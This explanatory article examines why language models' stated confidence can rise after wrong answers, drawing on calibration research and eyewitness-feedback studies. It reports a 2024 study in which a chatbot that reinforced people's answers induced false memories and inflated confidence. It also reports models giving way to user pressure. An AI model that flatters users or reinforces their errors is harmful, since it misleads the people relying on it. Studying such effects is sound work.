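# Why a language model's stated confidence can rise after it commits to a wrong answer

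## What it means for confidence to rise after an answer

A large language model answers questions by predicting what text comes next, and its answers are sometimes wrong. Users can ask the model how sure it is, and it will reply with a number or a phrase. This stated confidence can change during the conversation, and sometimes it rises after a wrong answer. Psychologists know of a similar effect in eyewitnesses, who may become more confident after picking the wrong person out of a police lineup.

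Suppose a user asks a model to name the capital of Kazakhstan and give its confidence as a percentage. The model replies that the capital is probably Almaty and gives a confidence of 70%. The correct answer is Astana, which replaced Almaty as the capital in 1997. When the user asks whether the model is sure, it replies that yes, Almaty is the capital, and gives a confidence of 90%.

Describing this as the model "becoming more confident" combines three things. The model held its answer, meaning that it gave Almaty both times; a switch to Astana would have been a flip. It also sounded firmer, because it dropped the word "probably", and it reported a higher probability. Any of these can happen without the others. A model that keeps Almaty but lowers its probability to 50% has held its answer while reporting less confidence. A model can also drop "probably" and still report 70%.

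Researchers can score how firmly a statement is worded, separately from other measures of confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to rate statements from 0.0 to 1.0, with "This is certainly the case" rated above "This might be the case". The rating instructions give the maximum score to a reply that dodges the question, so a reply can score high without expressing belief in any particular answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models attach the same hedging words to quite different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions, so the absence of a word like "probably" is weak evidence about a model's numerical confidence.

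### Where the numbers come from

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far, called its context. The software picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. When the model writes "Almaty", its context already includes the words "The capital is probably", which it wrote itself.

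The same holds from one turn to the next. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the model's input at each turn as all earlier user messages and model replies, plus the newest message. So when the user asks "are you sure?", the model's input includes its own earlier reply, "Almaty, 70%". Commitment here means that a model or a person has stated an answer and still has it in view. It doesn't imply resolve or a stake in being right.

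Stated confidence is the certainty that a model or person reports when asked. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) used a format with a sum and its answer, followed by a line such as "Confidence: 19%". The model generates that percentage as text. *ConfTuner* (2025) makes this explicit by computing the probability that the model gives to each number from 0 to 100 as the next token after "Confidence: ". The model produces a report of 90% by the same process as the answer "Almaty", and anything in the context can affect it. For example, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attitude cues in the prompt raise the stated number without bringing it closer to the model's internal confidence.

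Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, not from the confidence it reports. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives a formula for the simplest version, which multiplies these probabilities together, each conditional on the tokens before it. If "Almaty" splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.95 and 0.99, the product is about 0.56. Because each extra token can only shrink the product, this method tends to give longer answers lower scores. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore take the geometric mean. In this example, that is the cube root of the product, about 0.83. Both measures mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing, because a model that might equally have written "The city of Almaty" must split its probability between the two phrasings.

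A worse problem with tracking token probability through a conversation is that it also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer fixed, and changed only the text in front of it. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Neither prompt added evidence for or against the answers. A later turn in a conversation always puts different text in front of the answer, so a rise in token probability between turns could come from the wording alone.

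The remaining measure, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and read off the probability of (A). The model doesn't have to write a percentage, but it does have to read the answer again. Kadavath and colleagues note that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible, so taking the measurement may affect the result. These measures are not interchangeable, since Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found them moving in different directions within a single conversation.

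### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. The usual example, given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, is that out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so we can't tell whether 70% was calibrated for Almaty alone.

The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

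ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It reports 0.9 confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 it reports 0.6 and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 0.55 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. If a follow-up question then raised every reported confidence by 0.05 without changing any answers, the ECE would rise to 0.16.

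Because the formula takes an absolute value, ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. It would also go up if stated confidence stayed the same and the follow-up led the model to change some right answers to wrong ones. A higher ECE on the second turn can therefore occur whether confidence rose, stayed the same or fell. Small differences in ECE between papers also mean little, because studies group answers differently. Guo and colleagues cut the confidence scale into equal intervals, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each group.

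AUROC, the other common summary, is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one kind, such as a right answer, scores higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind, such as a wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### What can follow an answer

After the model has written "Almaty", it may simply process that answer again as the conversation continues. It may build on the answer, for example by describing a building in Almaty when the user asks for the address of the parliament. It may argue for the answer if the user asks why. The user may also confirm it ("yes, that's right") or challenge it ("I don't think so", or "isn't it Astana?").

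These events differ in how much information they provide about whether the answer is right. A user's confirmation or challenge provides some, depending on how much the user knows. Seeing the answer again provides none. Building on the answer and arguing for it fall in between, because working through the reasons may turn up a fact the first answer overlooked. But the model could produce a fluent paragraph in favour of Almaty whether or not Almaty is the capital.

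### What a rational reasoner would expect

Probability theory has a rule about this, and it gives a standard to hold both people and models against. Let H be the claim that the answer is right, and E some event that may or may not occur, such as the user agreeing. Then

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is the reasoner's present belief, and the right side is the average of the two beliefs it might hold later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Because the two sides are equal, a rational reasoner cannot expect to be more confident tomorrow, on average, than it is today. If it could foresee the rise, it should already have raised its confidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* shows that, as a consequence, a high chance of seeing weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of seeing strong evidence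 in the other.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which an analyst thinks it equally likely that a process succeeds half the time or that it has some unknown success rate. Five successes in a row raise the analyst's belief in the unknown rate from 0.50 to about 0.84. The sixth trial has a chance of about 0.80 of succeeding, which would raise the belief to 0.90, and a chance of about 0.20 of failing, which would lower it to 0.60. The belief will therefore probably rise again, but its expected value after the sixth trial is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84, the same as before the trial.

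In the Almaty example, this means a model can't coherently go from 70% to 90% both when the user agrees and when the user objects, if those were the only replies it considered possible. If one reply raises its confidence, the other must lower it.

The standard is stricter for wrong answers. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that a reasoner's belief in the truth, averaged over the evidence that the truth tends to produce, never falls below its starting point. "Almaty is the capital" is a claim that is either true or false, so belief in it should on average fall or stay the same over the cases where such a claim is false. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on a statistics blog, gives an example in which belief in a claim starts at 0.50 and moves to an expected 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false.

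This is a statement about averages, so a single rise in confidence after a wrong answer does not contradict it. In Francetich and Kreps' example, Alice gives a probability of 0.1 to her die being loaded towards five. The die is loaded, but there is still an 80% chance that her next throw shows something other than five and lowers her probability slightly, to 0.096, so evidence can mislead her even if she is entirely rational. The proof also assumes that the reasoner correctly judges how likely each piece of evidence is. A model that misjudges how often users object to correct answers would not meet that assumption.

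Researchers have started to test models against the rule. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's belief before and after it reasons about a question, then fits a line predicting the change from the starting belief. A martingale is a quantity with no expected drift, and for a rational reasoner the slope of the line should be zero. The paper found predictable changes across many models and kinds of question, with beliefs tending to move further in the direction they already leaned. The slope catches only some violations. If confidence in every answer rose by exactly 0.1, whatever its starting point, the slope would be zero but the increase would still break the rule. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) states the same requirement for a model that reads a series of its own earlier answers, whose belief should not shift systematically as the series grows.

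### A rise that happens to no single answer

The average confidence of a set of answers can rise without the model becoming more confident in any of them. For example, a model might give 100 wrong answers, reporting 0.9 confidence on 50 and 0.6 on the other 50, for a mean of 0.75. When a user challenges all of them, the model changes 5 of the answers it gave at 0.9 and 40 of those it gave at 0.6. As one would hope, it mostly changes the answers it was less sure of. The remaining wrong answers are 45 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.6, with a mean of (45 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 55, or about 0.85.

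The challenge removed the less confident answers from the sample and left the stated confidence of the other 55 unchanged. The mean confidence of the remaining wrong answers is therefore 0.10 higher than the mean before the challenge. A researcher who compared only these two means might wrongly conclude that challenging a model makes it more confident in its wrong answers.

The conditions for this mistake occur in real models. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) gave seven models 2,000 true statements, once neutrally, once with the user insisting that the statement was true and once with the user insisting that it was false. Each version was a fresh prompt, so the neutral one measured confidence without pressure from the user. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged about 89% neutral confidence on statements where it kept its verdict when the user contradicted it, and about 71% on those where it gave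 way. Comparing the average for all statements before the pressure with the average for only the held verdicts afterwards would therefore show a rise even if no individual score had changed. The gap was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 81% against 78%. For GPT-4o-mini, confidence was lower on the held verdicts, at 71% against 76%, so the same comparison would show a fall. Because the direction of the bias varies between models, a reader can't assume one and correct for it afterwards.

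The remedy is to measure the same items before and after. Confidence in the 55 surviving answers was 0.85 both times, so it did not rise. Flipped answers need separate treatment because their two scores are about different claims. If the model first reports 60% for Almaty and then 80% for Astana, averaging the scores mixes its confidence in one city with its confidence in the other. To learn how confidence in Almaty changed, the researcher has to ask about Almaty both times.

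Measuring confidence twice doesn't show why it changed, since a second question, a longer conversation or randomness in the replies could also move the number. Testing for this requires a control, in which the same items get a follow-up without the factor being studied. Tran kept the first turn identical and varied only the user's second message, which in one version simply asked the model to answer again. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, stated confidence fell by an average of 0.17 after a challenge that offered a wrong replacement answer, but it also fell by 0.10 after the simple request. The challenge itself therefore appears to account for only about 0.07 of the 0.17 drop.

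## How confirming feedback changes what eyewitnesses report

Eyewitness experiments are a convenient way to study confidence in wrong answers, because the experimenter can make sure every answer is wrong. If a photo lineup leaves out the culprit, anyone who picks a face has picked an innocent person. The experimenter can then tell some of these witnesses, chosen at random, that they picked correctly, give others no feedback, and ask everyone how sure they were.

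The psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published the first experiment of this kind in 1998. *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022) describes how 352 people watched security footage of a gunman entering a Target store and then looked at five photographs, none of which showed him. All of them picked someone. The experimenter told some of them "Good. You identified the actual suspect," told others that the suspect was a different person in the lineup, and told the rest nothing. Soon afterwards, the witnesses answered the kind of questions lawyers ask at a trial, such as how certain they had been when they made the identification, how good a view they got of the gunman's face, how much attention they paid to it, and whether they would testify.

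Witnesses who heard the confirming remark remembered being more certain than witnesses who got no feedback. They also remembered having a better view and paying closer attention, and they were more willing to testify. Psychologists call this the post-identification feedback effect.

Most of these questions are about the past. Learning that she picked the police's suspect gives a witness good reason to become more confident, but it can't change how certain she was when she made her choice or how good her view was. If randomly assigned groups give different answers on average, some witnesses have therefore misreported the past. Researchers usually ask a language model how confident it is now, rather than how confident it was earlier.

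The design also avoids the selection problem described in the previous section. Witnesses were randomly assigned to hear the remark or not, and all the ratings were about their original pick, so less confident witnesses could not drop out of the average by changing their answers.

### How large the effect is

*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) repeated the experiment with 253 students and a new video, in which a man on a roof drops an object into an air shaft. The experimenter explained that the object was a bomb and showed each student six photographs of men who fitted the bomber's general description. The bomber was not among them. The experimenter encouraged students who hesitated, and every student chose a photograph.

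Some students were then told that they had identified the actual suspect, others were told that the suspect was a different number, and the rest were told nothing about whether they were right. The feedback came either immediately or two days later, and the questions came on either the first day or the third. These delays made no significant difference, so the figures below average over them. Certainty is rated from 0% to 100% and everything else from 0 to 10.

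| What the witness reported | Heard "right" | Heard nothing | Heard "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty at the time of the choice | 70% | 41% | 44% |
| Quality of view | 7.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Attention to the face | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Ease of picking the person | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Willingness to testify | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

One short remark therefore raised witnesses' remembered certainty by about 30 percentage points. Psychologists often measure such a gap with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The standard deviation here was about 25 points, and d was 1.19. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. If the answers followed a bell curve, a d of 1.19 would mean that about 88% of the witnesses who heard the remark reported more certainty than the average witness who heard nothing.

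Other laboratories have found the same effect. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) pooled 20 experimental tests with more than 2,400 witnesses. Confirming feedback had large effects on witnesses' memories of how certain they had been, how good their view was and how much attention they paid. It had smaller effects on their answers to factual questions, such as how long the culprit was in view. *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) drew on 7,000 participants from the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia, and again found large effects across laboratories and experimental methods.

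The National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a slide presentation covering both reviews, lists effect sizes for the separate questions. Confirming feedback had a d of 0.98 for both certainty and willingness to testify, 0.90 for having a good basis for the identification, 0.86 for how easy it was, 0.58 for view and 0.48 for attention. Its effect on remembered certainty was therefore about twice its effect on remembered attention.

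Confirming feedback makes more mistaken witnesses sound convincing, which averages don't show. Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, cites the 2014 review's finding that 6% of mistaken witnesses who received no feedback reported certainty of 80% or more, compared with 29% of those who were told they were right, nearly five times the share. Still, about seven in ten mistaken witnesses stayed below 80% even after an authority figure told them they were right.

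### When witnesses hear that they were wrong

Telling witnesses they were wrong changes their reports much less than telling them they were right. In the 2003 experiment, disconfirmed witnesses remembered being 44% certain, against 41% for those who received no feedback. This difference was not significant (d = 0.13) and was in the opposite direction from what one would expect. Their ratings of view, attention and willingness to testify were somewhat lower than the control group's, but the average of the nine ratings other than certainty did not differ significantly either (d = 0.24). Douglass and Steblay also found smaller effects when they compared disconfirming feedback with no feedback across the experiments in their review.

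Some asymmetry would be reasonable if the witnesses were reporting their present belief. A witness who is 41% sure and fully trusts the experimenter should move up 59 points after hearing "right" and down 41 after "wrong". Confidence actually rose by about 30 points after "right" and by about 3 after "wrong". If those were changes in present belief, they would break the rule from the previous section, because the witness could expect her confidence to rise whichever remark she heard.

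The size of the asymmetry varies between experiments, though. In the original 1998 study, disconfirming feedback did lower remembered certainty. In a 1994 experiment by Elizabeth Luus and Wells, people became more certain when they heard that a second witness had picked the same person, and less certain when they heard that the witness had picked someone else.

The clearest exception is *When Snitches Corroborate*, by Erickson, Lampinen and colleagues. They staged the theft of a laptop in front of 193 students, one at a time, and had each student pick the thief from a lineup that didn't include her. Two days later the experimenter telephoned and gave each student one of four reports about the case. Average certainty, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.76 among students told that the woman they picked had confessed, 4.41 among those told that the man caught with the laptop had named her, 4.13 among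 those told that he refused to name anyone, and 3.79 among those told that he had named a different woman.

None of the three differed significantly from the last group on that question. When the researchers combined it with related questions about view, attention and willingness to testify, the only significant difference was that students whose choice he had contradicted scored lower than the group without feedback. This is the reverse of the usual pattern. It is weaker evidence against the confirming effect than it may seem, because conditions averaged fewer than 50 students and the confession was still associated with a rise of about half a standard deviation. But it does show that disconfirmation can lower confidence. Erickson and colleagues note earlier suggestions that the effect of disconfirming feedback depends on its wording.

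Brewer, Sauer and colleagues (2021), in *Eyewitness identifications of multiple culprits*, showed 557 people a simulated crime with two culprits and then a separate lineup for each. Hearing that the first identification was wrong could also make witnesses worse at the second lineup.

In each of these experiments, witnesses who heard that they were wrong did not report significantly more certainty than witnesses who heard nothing. A language model that became surer of its answer because a user rejected it would differ from these witnesses.

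### Real cases and longer delays

Witnesses can get confirmation without being told they chose correctly. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe an experiment by Steve Charman and Vanessa Quiroz in which some of the lineup administrators knew which photograph showed the suspect. Only witnesses who picked that photograph reported inflated confidence. Videotapes showed that administrators who knew which photograph it was were far more likely to smile when the witness chose it. A summons to testify may have a similar effect, since police and prosecutors would be unlikely to call a witness they thought had picked the wrong person. In a 2020 study by Laura Smalarz and Wells, simply asking mistaken witnesses to testify raised their confidence.

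The effect also appears in witnesses to real crimes. Daniel Wright and Elin Skagerberg, in *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* (2007), questioned 134 witnesses at a lineup centre in the United Kingdom, before and after they learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler (an innocent person added to the lineup). Before the feedback, several of their answers reliably distinguished those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler. The study can't show what happens to mistaken witnesses in particular, because a suspect may be innocent.

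In the standard laboratory experiment, witnesses report their confidence only after the feedback, so researchers can compare different people but can't show that any one witness's report changed. Greenspan and Loftus (2020), in *Eyewitness Confidence Malleability*, asked witnesses for their confidence at the lineup, gave them feedback a week later, and then asked them to remember how confident they had been. Witnesses who were told they were right remembered being more confident than they had originally reported.

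Remembered confidence also rose significantly over time in witnesses who received no feedback, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of feedback. In the 2003 experiment, students who answered the questions twice showed no such rise over two days, so the length of the delay may matter. Rehearsal and repeated questioning, covered in the next section, can also raise confidence without feedback.

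*Eyewitness Confidence Malleability* also tested a more direct kind of suggestion, using questions that falsely implied that the witness had been more or less confident than she had said. This feedback misrepresents her earlier report without implying anything about who committed the crime.

In people, at least, feedback also distorts confidence expressed in words instead of numbers. Kenchel, Greenspan and colleagues (2021), in *In your own words, how certain are you?*, let witnesses express confidence in words, in numbers or in both, and feedback distorted the reports in all three formats. This happened whether or not the culprit was in the lineup, and with both biased and unbiased instructions.

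### The link between certainty and accuracy

In 2002, Bradfield, Wells and Olson found that confirming feedback inflated the reports of both accurate and mistaken witnesses, but had a stronger effect on the mistaken ones. The 2014 review found the same. This difference makes it harder for a jury to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones by comparing their confidence. If feedback made every witness more confident by the same amount, the comparison would still work, although all of them would sound too sure.

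In their own experiment, Lebensfeld and Smalarz showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport, and gave half of them a lineup that included him. Among mistaken witnesses, average certainty was 51% without feedback and 66% after "Good job! You got the guy". Among accurate witnesses, it was 75% without feedback and 84% with it. The increase was larger for mistaken witnesses, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Accurate witnesses also started closer to the top of the scale, so they had less room to rise.

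Confirming feedback can make high certainty a weaker sign of accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, without feedback, 40 of 100 accurate witnesses report certainty of 80% or more, and so do 6 of 100 mistaken ones, as in the 2014 review. Then 40 of the 46 highly certain witnesses are right, or 87%. If everyone hears confirming feedback, the number of highly certain mistaken witnesses rises to 29. Even if the number of highly certain accurate witnesses rises to 60, only 60 of the 89 highly certain witnesses are right, or 67%.

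Confirming feedback to witnesses also appears to make it harder for other people to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. In a 2014 study, Smalarz and Wells filmed both kinds of witnesses giving testimony and showed the films to new participants. When the witnesses had heard no feedback, these evaluators believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. When the witnesses had been told they were right, the evaluators believed about 63% of both groups. Lebensfeld and Smalarz later found a similar pattern, in which feedback raised belief in mistaken witnesses from 33% to 57% but barely changed belief in accurate ones, from 70% to 68%. In Smalarz's dissertation, however, feedback did not reduce evaluators' ability to tell the two groups apart.

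Cross-examination did not help evaluators tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, even though 92% of the witnesses who had received feedback eventually conceded under questioning that it might have affected them. Witnesses also could not reliably tell whether feedback had affected their certainty. Those who denied that it had reported about as much certainty as those who admitted it, and both groups reported more than witnesses who had received no feedback.

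An eyewitness's certainty is useful evidence if outside influence hasn't changed it. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that under proper testing conditions, suspect identifications made with high initial confidence are surprisingly accurate, while those made with low confidence are prone to error. Researchers therefore want police to record a witness's certainty before anyone comments on the choice.

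Trial records suggest that mistaken eyewitnesses often start out unsure and become certain later. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined the trials of people whom DNA tests later cleared. In 92 of the 161 cases with a mistaken eyewitness (57%), he found testimony that the witness had been unsure at first. The records can't show that feedback caused the later certainty, and researchers still disagree about how much is known about these witnesses' initial confidence.

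### Why the reports change

The leading explanation is that witnesses work out their answers when asked. People rarely note how certain they are or how good a view they have, so a witness who is asked later has little to recall. She reasons instead from the feedback, which suggests that she picked the right man, and concludes that she must have seen him well and been fairly sure.

Wells and Bradfield tested this in 1999 by asking some witnesses to think privately for three minutes about their certainty, view and attention before hearing any feedback. This largely erased the effect, as one would expect if these witnesses could recall their earlier thoughts. The account also explains why feedback influences mistaken witnesses more. An innocent person's face matches the memory of the culprit poorly, so the witness recognizes the face only weakly and relies more on what the experimenter says.

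Other predictions have had less support. Wells and colleagues expected a two-day wait before the feedback to weaken its effect, as three minutes of private thought had, because witnesses would have time to form their own views. The wait did not significantly weaken the effect. Perhaps people don't reflect on their certainty unless prompted, but the experiment also had only modest power to detect an influence of delay. Greenspan and Loftus's result doesn't fit easily either, since their witnesses had stated their confidence before the feedback and still remembered it as higher a week later. They may have forgotten the original figure by then.

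Erickson and colleagues suggest that their confirming feedback failed because the students had strong memories, but this explanation doesn't fit their design well. Every student picked an innocent woman, whose face should have seemed a poor match to anyone who remembered the thief well.

The alternative is that feedback changes the memory itself, or blocks access to it. A temporary block should lift with time. In a 1996 experiment by Paul Windschitl, misleading labels led people to mistake new faces for ones they had seen before, but the error was gone after 48 hours. The feedback effect did not fade this way in the 2003 experiment. Witnesses who heard "right" and answered immediately remembered being 64% certain, and those who answered two days later remembered being 76% certain, a difference that was not statistically significant.

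This result is evidence against a temporary block, but a lasting change is still possible. Smalarz and Wells reported in 2014 that confirming a mistaken identification impaired witnesses' memory for the real culprit. Inference about one's past certainty would not explain that impairment. Both accounts may be right, with inference inflating witnesses' certainty and a change in memory making the culprit harder to recognise later.

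### A chatbot as the interviewer

A language model can also give the feedback. In 2024 Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked some of them questions about it, five of which were misleading. One group answered in a survey, and another talked to a language-model chatbot that reinforced their answers. The chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as a control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. A week later, participants who had talked to it were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was in theirs.

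The misleading questions account for part of this. The comparison with the survey is better evidence about feedback, because both groups were asked the same questions. But the chatbot was also conversational, so its agreement with people may not explain the whole difference.

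## What repetition, choice and challenge do to human confidence

Witnesses can also become surer of a mistake even when nobody tells them they were right. Police may interview a witness several times, and she may describe the same details each time. A lawyer may later prepare her for trial or challenge her account in court. She may learn nothing new about the crime from any of this.

### Answering the same questions again

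Shaw and McClure (1996), in *Repeated Postevent Questioning Can Lead to Elevated Levels of Eyewitness Confidence*, staged an interruption in a college classroom and later questioned witnesses. In their first experiment, 57 participants answered questions five times over five weeks. In their second, 79 participants answered questions three times over five days. The final session included both repeated and new questions. Participants were more confident in their answers to the repeated questions, but those answers were no more accurate. Each participant answered both kinds of question, so differences in confidence between people can't explain the gap.

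An average over all answers doesn't show what happened to the wrong ones. Odinot (2008), in *Eyewitness confidence*, looked at them separately in an experiment run with Wolters and Lavender. The results cover 62 students who watched a 20-minute television programme in which two storylines lead to a car accident. Of these students, 29 answered 15 questions about the programme after one week and again after three. All 62 answered 30 questions after five weeks, including those 15, and rated their confidence in each detail from 1 to 7.

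| Average confidence | Repeated questions | New questions, same students | Students not questioned before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong details | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Correct details | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Repeated questioning therefore raised confidence in wrong details by 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the comparison. The larger figure is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is less than the typical effect of confirming feedback on how certain people remember being. Confidence in correct details rose by about as much, so confidence remained a moderately useful guide to accuracy. Practice also helped the students remember more. They gave an average of 22.5 correct details for the repeated questions and 15.7 for the new ones, without making significantly more errors.

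Not every experiment shows the effect. In 2006, Odinot and Wolters found only a small, non-significant increase in confidence, which Odinot attributes to confidence already being near the top of the scale. In 1998, Ebbesen and Rienick found no evidence of an increase.

Odinot's students rated their confidence only once, at the end, so the experiment didn't track whether it changed. Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, measured confidence twice. In this preregistered study, 56 people watched a film of an assault and were interviewed immediately and again two weeks later. On four occasions between the interviews, half of them wrote down everything they remembered. Their average confidence in wrong statements rose by 6.5 percentage points, while their confidence in correct statements barely changed. In the other group, neither changed significantly.

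This rise is much smaller than the 30 points that one confirming remark added in the 2003 experiment by Wells, Olson and Charman. Part of this rise could also come from selection, if by the second interview people had forgotten the errors they were least sure of.

The usual explanation for the effect of repetition is that recalling something makes it easier to recall next time, and people treat ease of recall as a sign that a memory is accurate. Gustafsson and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Kelley and Lindsay that supports this. Some participants saw possible answers to general knowledge questions before being asked the questions. They later gave those answers faster and with more confidence, even when the answers were wrong.

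The explanation fits Gustafsson and colleagues' own data less well. They counted long pauses and hedges such as "I think", which are signs of struggling to remember. Both became less common by the second interview, whether or not people had rehearsed and whether or not their statements were right. Stated confidence, however, rose only for the wrong statements of people who had rehearsed. So in people, too, wording can become firmer without a rise in stated confidence.

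### Preparing for cross-examination

For *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*, Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981) staged a theft in front of 80 unsuspecting people and then showed them a picture lineup. Some picked the thief and others an innocent person. An experimenter playing a prosecutor then briefed half of each group, suggesting that they rehearse answers to questions they might face in cross-examination.

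Witnesses who had this briefing were more confident that they had picked the thief. Most of the increase came from the mistaken witnesses, and among briefed witnesses, confidence was no longer related to accuracy. The researchers then showed the cross-examinations to 152 mock jurors, who were more likely to vote guilty when the witness had been briefed.

The experiment was small, and jurors saw only nine or ten witnesses for each combination of accuracy and briefing. The briefing also combined several influences. A witness who rehearses her answers repeats her identification and thinks of ways to defend it. The briefing may also have acted as confirming feedback, as a simple request to testify can, so we can't attribute the whole increase to rehearsal.

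### After placing a bet

Making a choice may raise confidence even if the person never has to repeat or defend it. In 1968 the psychologists Robert Knox and James Inkster asked people at a racetrack about their horse's chances, either just before or just after they placed a bet. Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, which DePalma (2007) quotes in *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets*, describes those who had just bet as much more confident, although nothing about the horses had changed.

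Other researchers have repeated the finding. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, interviewed visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition just before or just after they committed to playing a game of chance, and reported strong support for Knox and Inkster's reasoning. Racegoers might have become more confident by studying the horses a little longer before betting, but studying would not help anyone win a game of chance. Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991), in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, questioned 129 bettors at a racetrack in West Virginia and found more confidence after the bet.

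The finding therefore doesn't depend on one laboratory, but the studies all compare people who are about to bet with different people who have already bet. This is a weakness because a doubtful person might leave without betting or switch to a horse she likes better, which would make the second group more confident. Interviewing people just before they bet reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The studies also measured confidence before anyone knew the outcome, so they concern choices in general, not wrong choices specifically.

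### Two explanations for the effect of choosing

One explanation is that people want their thoughts to be consistent. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts conflict with each other or with what they have done. Someone who has just bet on a horse but doubts it will win can ease this discomfort by becoming more confident in the horse.

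Festinger also expected more important choices to produce more dissonance. Stevick and colleagues tested this by comparing bets below and above $5, and found no significant relationship between bet size and confidence. This counts somewhat against the dissonance explanation, but the test was weak because the bettors chose their own stakes, and a $10 bet may matter less to a rich person than a $2 bet does to a poor one.

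The other explanation is that people treat their own choice as evidence. This can be reasonable when they have forgotten their reasons. A woman who remembers choosing a horse but not why may infer that she had good reasons. At the betting window, though, she still knows her reasons and has already taken them into account, so treating the choice as further evidence counts them twice.

Suppose a bettor gives her horse a 70% chance in a two-horse race, or odds of 7 to 3. She also knows that the horses she picks win 70% of the time. If she wrongly treats her pick as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by 7/3 again and gets 49 to 9, or about 84%. This mistake alone raises her confidence by about 14 points, without any new evidence or any discomfort about her choice. Extra confidence that comes from having chosen, and not from new evidence, is called choice-supportive bias, and researchers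 have looked for it in language models too.

A vision experiment shows that a choice and a later judgment can agree even when the choice is wrong. In *A new perceptual illusion reveals mechanisms of sensory decoding*, Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) showed people a field of moving dots for one second. Most dots moved randomly, but 3%, 6% or 12% moved together in a direction within 22 degrees of a marked boundary. The observer pressed a key to report whether this direction was clockwise or anticlockwise of the boundary. On about 30% of trials, the observer then turned a line to show the exact direction.

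The observers' estimates fell on the side of the boundary they had just chosen, even when that side was wrong, and were too far from the boundary. The errors were largest when few dots moved together or the true direction was close to the boundary. People also chose the wrong side most often in these conditions.

Stocker and Simoncelli (2008), in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*, offer an explanation close to the idea of choice as evidence. They propose that an observer who has decided on one hypothesis interprets the evidence as though it were certainly true. In a simplified case, an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that the dots moved 5 degrees clockwise and a 40% chance that they moved 5 degrees anticlockwise. Her best average estimate is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5, or 1 degree clockwise. Once she has answered "clockwise", she ignores the other possibility and estimates 5 degrees,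 which makes her answers consistent but discards her uncertainty.

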